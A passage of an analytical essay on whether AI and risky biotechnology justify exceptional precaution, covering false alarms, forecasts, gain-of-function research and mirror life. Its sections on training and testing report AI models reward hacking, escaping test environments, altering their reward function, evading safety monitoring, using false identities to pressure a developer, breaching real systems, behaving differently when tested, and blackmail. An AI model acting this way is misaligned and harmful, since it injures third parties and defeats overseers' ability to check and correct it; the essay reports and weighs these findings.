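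Hansen and colleagues (2007) made the one serious attempt to check the critics' examples, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that people had described as needless regulation and accepted only four as real false alarms: a blight of American corn, swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, and the effect of irradiated food on consumers' health. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had used questionable criteria to label very uncertain risks as real. Hansen's categories also make the total look small, because they set aside cases where "the jury is still out" and alarms that never led to regulation, though those alarms may have been just as false.

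Even if the study had been done perfectly, it couldn't have shown how often alarms are right, because it started from a list of suspected false alarms. The best-known collection of ignored warnings has the opposite bias. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of the European case studies on early warnings are about dangers that governments neglected. A reviewer of the European Environment Agency's first volume remarked that nobody knows how often regulators get things right.

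Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, makes the opposite argument, using forecasts of AI progress. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by the AI sceptic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who fears an AI catastrophe, correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Bregman's comparison has some of the same fault as the one about coffee, because he chose a sceptic with a very bad forecasting record and a worrier with a very good one. The forecasts were also about what AI would be able to do. Kokotajlo's accuracy is a reason to listen to him about danger, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

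### Nobody records an extinction

No historian could ever list a technology that killed everyone. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a civilisation that develops 50 powerful technologies. If none of the technologies can cause extinction, all 1,000 civilisations survive. If each technology carries a 2% risk of extinction, about 364 survive (1,000 × 0.98⁵⁰). In both cases, historians on every surviving planet find a record of 50 technologies and no extinctions, so they can't tell from it whether their civilisation was safe or lucky. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

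The selection effect weakens the evidence for safety without adding evidence of danger, and it has limits. Some philosophers would count the historians' own existence as evidence. Safe technologies leave 1,000 planets with historians and risky ones leave 364, so on this view the historians should favour safety by nearly three to one. Anyone who applied the selection effect strictly could also never count failed predictions against someone who had predicted the end of the world every year since 1950, which is a good reason not to apply it that strictly.

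The effect also applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. Ehrlich's famines would have left plenty of survivors, so it doesn't excuse his false alarm. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect a few to have killed a tenth or a half of humanity, and none has. That is evidence that such close calls are rare, but it applies more to ordinary accidents than to a technology that does little harm until it suddenly does a great deal.

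### Warnings that come too early

In an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander imagines a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that it may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose, the doctor may be wrong several times and still be right to warn about the next dose. People who worry about AI are in a similar position. Developers have already passed the training ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty many times without killing everyone.

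A reader of the essay on Astral Codex Ten asked when the doctor should give up. Another replied with the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen, and thinks it equally likely to happen on each of the next 1,000 days. If nothing happens on the first day, that should barely change her mind. After 990 days without the event, she should put the chance that it will still happen at about 50%, because although she started out 99% sure, there was only a 1% chance of waiting this long if the event was going to happen. Alexander accepted the reasoning. He said that Fidel Castro living to 110 would have been little reason to think him immortal, but living to 150 would have been a good one.

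Nobody has the equivalent of a table of human lifespans for AI, and it isn't clear whether to count years, computing power or training data. But readers can still use the principle to judge who should change their minds. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full nine months later with little visible harm. People who had been sure that GPT-2 was dangerous should have lost some confidence in their judgement, but those who had given it a 2% chance of causing serious trouble learned very little.

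Early warnings have a downside even when they are reasonable. Aaronson worries that if people call every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public will learn to dismiss AI safety. Weather forecasters have long had the same worry about storm warnings, and the briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning. By that standard, Hubinger's 10% is a better warning than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because a decade without a catastrophe would not discredit him.

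### Warnings that people acted on

A warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm afterwards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The layer has begun to recover. We can tell that this warning prevented harm because scientists could measure the damage and calculate what more CFCs would have done. But most governments acted only after the hole was found. Thierer could approve of acting in that order, but Yudkowsky doubts it would be possible with a superintelligence.

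It is harder to judge whether the warnings about nuclear proliferation were false alarms, because we can't know how many countries would have built weapons without them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but so did America's promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and many governments may never have wanted a bomb.

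Comparing countries can sometimes show whether a precaution was necessary. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might have failed when the year 2000 arrived, and little went wrong. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so some of that spending was probably unnecessary.

### How heavy is the burden of proof?

The record of past technologies gives a starting estimate of the risk, which evidence about AI can raise or lower. Under Laplace's rule, something that has never happened in *n* cases has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Counting 100 major technologies gives about 1%, and counting 1,000 gives about 0.1%. The rule is crude, and nobody knows how many technologies to count. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to assuming at least a 1%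 chance of some unprecedented catastrophe. The objection is sensible, because a count of 100 would give the same 1% for any new technology, including a new kind of bicycle.

Evidence changes the estimate by multiplying the odds. A finding that is ten times more likely if superintelligence is deadly than if it is safe raises the odds of danger tenfold. In the earlier example that counted only people now alive, the break-even point was a 20% risk. Yudkowsky's own confidence is closer to 95%.

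| Starting estimate | Strength of evidence needed to reach 20% | Needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 250 to 1 | 19,000 to 1 |

If a medical test detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 4% of healthy people, a positive result is roughly 25 times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is healthy. A frightening story or a list of ignored warnings is much weaker evidence. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* argues that claims of near-term extinction from AI start out implausible and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change this. The first claim is a fair reading of the record, but judging the second requires examining the evidence about AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two veterans of disputes over nuclear power and climate, makes a similar point from the sceptical side. It argues that new risks usually turn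 out to resemble old ones, and recommends checking the actual pathways to disaster.

So the burden of proof falls on people who want the exception. They need to identify a specific mechanism and give evidence that it operates in real systems. A ban enforced by airstrikes needs stronger evidence than a reporting rule, because a mistaken ban does more damage. But supporters of a ban don't have to prove that Yudkowsky is right to be nearly certain. If only people now alive count and the starting estimate is 1%, evidence as strong as one good medical test would be about enough.

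## Is AI different in kind from earlier technologies?

People who want an exception for AI claim that it differs from reactors, drugs and the Internet in several ways. Its makers cannot read its goals. It may behave well in tests but differently afterwards. It can help build better AI, copies of it can act all over the world at once, and its worst failure might leave nobody alive to try again.

Such features matter only if they make a catastrophe more likely or harder to recover from. In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas argues that even if AI is quite unlike ordinary software, it doesn't follow that governments should regulate it more heavily. Like Williamson and Lind, he wants rules aimed at particular harms. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from novelty or speed alone, but it doesn't address the concern that AI could take away the chance to correct a mistake.

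### Training instead of design

Engineers choose what each part of a bridge is for, whereas AI developers mostly choose tasks and a way of scoring them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If cheating earns a high score, it becomes more common too, which researchers call reward hacking.

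According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it saw signs of reward hacking in February 2026 while training a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and rolled back three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% of the tasks had problems, including openings for cheating, corrupted tasks and wrong settings.

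Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the trained model tried to escape from its test environment, attacked internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, altered its own reward function and got around safety monitoring. It had not behaved as dangerously before this training, so it is fairly clear that the training caused the change. But the training used a higher concentration of bad tasks than ordinary training does, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm ordinary training causes.

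Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion from the way developers train AI. They think a mature system's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", whatever its makers do. They compare training to evolution, which nobody could have expected to produce a species that enjoys ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution can change only genes, which hold very little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every number in the network directly. They think upbringing is a closer comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. (The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.)

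Anthropic's experiment partly supports both sides. The model cheated because its developers had rewarded cheating, much as Barnett and colleagues would expect, and the developers found the cause. But they had to run the finished model and watch it to learn that the habit had spread to attacks on computer systems. The result supports the claim that developers can't infer a system's aims from the tasks they set, but it offers little support for the claim that no training could give a system good aims.

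People have also used earlier products without knowing how they worked. Doctors used anaesthetics for over a century without knowing how they caused unconsciousness. They could still learn the safe doses by trial, because an anaesthetic doesn't try to get around precautions.

### Behaviour under test

A crash test is useful because a car will behave the same way on the road. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately built cars that behaved differently when tested, with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until it ended. Investigators could look for that code, and someone had decided to write it. If an AI system learns to recognise tests, there may be no such code to find and nobody to blame.

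The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking and deliberately given it Internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one, it used false identities to pressure a software developer.

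Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being evaluated, and nobody can tell from the score which explanation is right. Improvements from training should carry over to ordinary use, but if the models noticed the evaluation, their good results are poor evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

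In another group of incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no Internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In at least one case, a real website had the same name as an invented target. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own lax security and two faults in the models: they explained away evidence against their starting assumption, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. So a model's guess about whether it is in a test can make the test misleading and, if the guess is wrong, can make the model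 dangerous.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue in *「超知能」近づく？* (2026) that the hacking stories are really about poor security, and that companies use the phrase "rogue model" to shift responsibility onto their products. Gebru and Bender are right that better security would have prevented the four incidents. The models were also following instructions to break into something, which makes their behaviour less sinister than an unprompted attack. But poor security explains only how the models reached the Internet, not why they carried on once there were signs that the targets were real.

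The incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, although a version of Claude was reviewing Claude's own behavior, and the fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed until August.

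### AI that helps to build AI

Machine tools have made better machine tools since the industrial revolution, and engineers use computers to design computer chips. AI might be different because it could do the inventing itself. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next doubling. Each doubling would then take less time than the last. If the first took 12 months and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, the infinite series would finish in five years (12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months), though in practice something would interrupt it. If each doubling instead took 25% longer than the last, progress would slow down even with AI's help.

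METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to measure how strong this effect already is. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that without AI the pace would have been roughly 1.2 times the earlier one.

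Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic promised tighter security and monitoring by the time AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company said it had not reached that threshold. METR's finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

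Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also thinks its measure may exaggerate the real improvement, because the measure covers tasks that are easy to check. METR sees no major obstacle to another year of progress, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

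METR is better known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes successfully half the time. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before its latest update. For that update, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Their *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

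An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job that takes a person eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows it. METR also warned in May 2026 that the tasks it was then using could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

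Horizons are much shorter in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, against benchmark-based estimates 33 and 41 times longer. He adds that the gap is growing. But progress inside OpenAI has been quick too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks unaided:

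| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months, so their progress had not plateaued.

The agents' success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. They are weakest where the work needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

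Weak spots like these limit how fast the whole process can go. If AI did 90% of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. The 2026 results are evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but they don't yet show that this development can run without people, which the most alarming forecasts require.

### Copies and second chances

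A company that has trained one AI system can copy it, including its knowledge and its faults, onto as many machines as it can afford, whereas a surgeon who learns a new technique has to teach it to other surgeons. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counts the sharing of knowledge across copies as one of the main advantages human-level AI would have.

Ordinary software can also be copied quickly to many machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a few hours. The outage was expensive, but technicians repaired the computers because nothing in the software worked against the repairs. The danger from copying therefore already exists with ordinary software, and it grows as the copied software becomes more capable.

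Copies of a model don't all behave alike, either. In AISI's test, the same model stayed within bounds in 34 runs and went outside them in nine. Someone who tested such a model ten times would have about a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. Rarer faults are harder to catch. A fault that appears once in ten million uses has only a 1% chance of appearing in 100,000 tests, but it would appear about 100 times a day in a system used a billion times a day.

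Whether that matters depends on whether people can recover from the first bad case. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try, because engineers can test their ideas only before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between before and after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can see problems and correct them, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual progress won't prevent disaster, just as dragons raised slowly will still roast their keepers once they are grown. Barnett and colleagues reasonably object that this analogy isn't based on any data.

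The 2026 incidents were the kind of failure Barnett and colleagues hope for, small enough to survive and visible enough to study. Anthropic responded with software that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weak systems to fail in visible ways, so the incidents don't show which view is right. The evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view would be stronger if the same corrections kept working on systems that could conceal what they were doing. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from one model before the next arrives.

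### The case for a normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes present AI, forecasts its future, and recommends how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They think it is a mistake to compare a machine's intelligence with an unaided human's, because what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and people gain power from technology, including AI.

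Their restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), emphasises the many steps between an increase in capability and any effect on society. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the last century, though the drawbacks are obvious. Even Kokotajlo, who forecast AI's abilities well in 2021, has conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction.

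Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in May 2026, objects that such surveys leave out companies' automated use and probably miss the heaviest users. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether work will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, not about AI.

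The reply is most persuasive against the idea that people with AI will always outperform AI alone. Garry Kasparov made a similar claim about chess for nearly twenty years after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, but from about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because it rewards speed. They make the testable predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

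The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from history. Its paper *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) traces neural networks to the 1940s and machine learning to the 1950s, and credits recent progress to more data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing. ITIF doubts that AI will match the effect of electricity, and expects no single moment when everyone agrees that machines have reached human-level intelligence. Even if all of this is true, AI could still be dangerous, since the physics behind the atomic bomb also developed over decades before the sudden destruction of Hiroshima.

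Slow adoption is strong evidence about AI's effects on jobs and economic growth, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a dangerous system could cause one without being adopted by hospitals or airports. Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but in 2026 models entered real organisations' systems during testing. And when AI speeds up its own development, its users are AI researchers, who adopt it very quickly. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

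Narayanan and Kapoor have a good response to the second point. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system and can't be removed by redesigning it. A two-year drug trial, for example, would still take two years. On safety, they say that controlling AI doesn't require it to share human values and doesn't look especially hard. The four Claude incidents partly support this view, since stronger barriers would have prevented them. But the incidents also show that a leading company with strong reasons to be careful failed to put those barriers in place.

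### Can anything prove Yudkowsky wrong?

Barnett and colleagues object mainly to the method of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they say that a theory about how training works should also make predictions about today's systems, and that the book offers parables instead. Its online supplement does list real cases as signs of "alien drives", including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a version of the chatbot Grok that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours, and that chatbots rarely behave this way. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour as weak evidence because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. By that reasoning, Barnett and colleagues say, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office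 might be planning to poison everyone.

One reader of the essay replied that an AI with human drives would still be dangerous, as a selfish superintelligent human would be. Another thought that some kinds of deception won't appear until systems are much more capable, so their absence now is weak evidence of safety. Both replies are fair, but the second makes the theory even harder to test. If only bad behaviour counts as evidence, observations can support the theory but never weaken it.

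Parts of Yudkowsky's argument can still be tested. It implies that training will produce harmful tendencies nobody intended, and that some systems will behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's experiment confirmed a version of the first prediction in 2026, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about the second. Yudkowsky should become less confident if more capable models keep behaving well when they cannot tell a test from real use. He and Soares would strengthen their case by saying how much that result would lower their confidence.

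The normal-technology view is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. To their credit, they are building a public system to warn when AI agents cross thresholds that would cast doubt on their claims.

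### What forecasters expect

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, revised its forecast after METR's report in November 2026. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training chatbots from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

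These judgements come from a few people who study AI risk for a living, not from a survey. Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress, at least in software. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 in January, and about a month later wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that they already looked much too conservative. Patel argued in December 2025 that companies wouldn't be paying to teach models one skill at a time if human-like learners were close. By November 2026 he too had moved towards earlier dates.

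How soon powerful AI arrives is a separate question from whether it kills everyone. Two large studies collected opinions on the danger, though both predate the evidence of 2026. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) debated each other for months and barely changed their minds.

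| Who | When | Chance of disaster from AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (survey) | 2023 | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for extinction or permanent loss of control |
| AI specialists (tournament) | 2022 | Median of 3% for extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | Median of about 0.4% for extinction by 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | 2026 | More than 10% for everyone's death within a decade |
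| Yudkowsky | 2025–26 | Around 95% if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust every row. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues harmful aims of its own, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because the true risk may be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. But the astronomers were right to report 2% in the meantime and to keep measuring.

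The evidence from 2026 should raise the lower estimates somewhat. Unintended harmful behaviour and faster AI research would be expected if superintelligence were deadly, but they are also fairly likely if AI is dangerous but correctable. If they are three times as likely in the first case, which is only a guess, a person who started at 1% should move to about 3%, and one who started at 5% to about 14%. Both estimates would still be below the 20% break-even point for people now alive, and far above the 0.1% that applies if the next 10,000 years count and humanity can wait.

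## Which parts of biotechnology could threaten everyone?

Most biotechnology could not cause a global disaster even if it failed badly. A company that makes insulin with modified bacteria can recall a spoiled batch. A faulty gene therapy can kill patients, but doctors then stop using it. Zolgensma, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease in infants, uses a virus to carry a working gene into the body, but that virus can't copy itself, so it can't spread to anyone else. If a modified crop goes wrong, farmers can plant different seed the next year, although they can't easily remove genes that have spread to wild plants.

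A pathogen that spreads from person to person is different because each case can cause more cases. If everyone who catches it infects two others, one case leads to a million new ones in the 20th round of infection, and 33 rounds would be enough to reach everyone on Earth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but nobody can take back a virus once it is spreading. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s returned and spread worldwide. It was so similar to the old samples that many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

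Very little biological research carries this danger. When the US government restricted gain-of-function research in July 2026, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research greatly benefits society (MyChesCo, *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, 2026). People who fear a biological catastrophe mostly worry about pathogens that researchers make more dangerous, known viruses that someone rebuilds, and mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist.

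### Enhanced pathogens

By 2011, bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. That year, news emerged that two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do.

The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, which might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Those ranges imply between 200 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

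Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, such an accident should be expected less than once in 33 billion years. It is hard to believe that anyone knows a laboratory's failure rate that well. Workers in several laboratories have caught SARS, and in 2014 American officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. But Lipsitch and Inglesby based their figure on high-security laboratories in general, and the best ones may well be safer.

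Defenders of the research also point to its benefits. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings that restrictions could leave the United States less prepared for future outbreaks. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, replies that scientists must study dangerous natural viruses but needn't create worse ones. When the Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public that it spreads between people only with difficulty, because they had already studied the natural virus. He asks defenders to name one test, drug or vaccine that came from making a pathogen more dangerous. This is a good challenge, though researchers can't always tell beforehand which experiments will do that.

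### Rebuilding known viruses

In 2005 American scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people, or nearly 3% of the world's population. The same share today would be more than 200 million people. The virus would probably kill a smaller share now, because doctors have antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many of its victims, and most people have some immunity from related strains. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Most countries stopped vaccinating the public after the disease was eradicated, though some governments keep stocks of the vaccine.

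The biologist Kevin Esvelt is among those who worry that AI will put such viruses within reach of more people. Nielsen (2026) describes in *Which Future?* how Esvelt's group cheaply made an openly available language model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The group concluded that releasing more capable models in the same way would spread the ability to make biological weapons, whatever safeguards companies added first.

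The record of past attacks is more reassuring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) draws on a database that includes 89 plots to release a biological agent. The plotters used an agent in 23 of these, never causing 100 or more casualties. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that Nielsen says wanted to kill nearly all humans, had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed and it killed people with nerve gas instead. A lack of skill may therefore partly explain the good record, and AI could change that.

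### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and known life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Mirror life couldn't evolve from existing life because too many molecules would have to flip at once, so it would exist only if someone built it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the scientists had spent years working towards making them. Two of the 38 explained in Think Global Health that immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or clear a mirror bacterium. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check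 would have similar trouble. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants. The scientists don't trust built-in safeguards, such as making the bacteria depend on a laboratory nutrient, because someone else could remove them.

The scientists gave no probability that this would happen. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* for the research organisation RAND. They think mirror life could do far more damage than pandemics or widespread war.

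Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so all of this is inferred from how ordinary molecules behave. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that mirror bacteria would find fewer nutrients they could use. According to Kz24 News, British scientific advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. A few existing antibiotics might still work, and researchers could probably develop vaccines. Supplying them in time would be difficult, though, and WHO doubts in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that anyone could protect every affected species.

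Despite these doubts, even a small chance of catastrophe is a good reason not to build a mirror bacterium, because there is so little to gain. The main proposed use of mirror life is to manufacture mirror molecules, which can make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But chemists can already make these molecules without a living organism, and the molecules can't reproduce, so the scientists who warned about mirror life want research on them to continue.

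Scientists and funders have largely accepted this. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would be safe. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ruled out federal funding for it. No government had banned it by September, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu, and some scientists thought a ban premature.

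They also disagree about which earlier steps to stop. Some would ban making a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. *Mirror Life* (2025) lists two articles on the dispute, including a September 2025 commentary in *Nature* by the chemist Ting Zhu on whether to stop research on mirror-image molecular biology. Stopping research too early would block useful drugs, but if governments wait until someone has nearly finished a mirror cell, they will have little time to act.

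The WHO says the ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away. Thierer would allow precaution only against threats that are both immediate and catastrophic, so mirror life is a difficult case for him. Kalra and colleagues argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about superintelligence. With mirror life, however, many of the scientists who understand the technology best agree with the argument, and giving the technology up would sacrifice very little.

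### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without coming close to causing human extinction. Some people would probably be immune, and others live on remote islands or could isolate themselves. In 1950 Australia released a virus that at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. The survivors bred, resistance spread, milder strains took over, and Australia still has many rabbits.

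A fungal disease has driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction, partly because the fungus infects many species and survives in water, so it doesn't die out when one host becomes rare. Mirror bacteria might likewise live in soil and other animals and keep infecting people. If they could infect people and thrive outdoors, they would be a more plausible cause of human extinction than a virus that needs human hosts.

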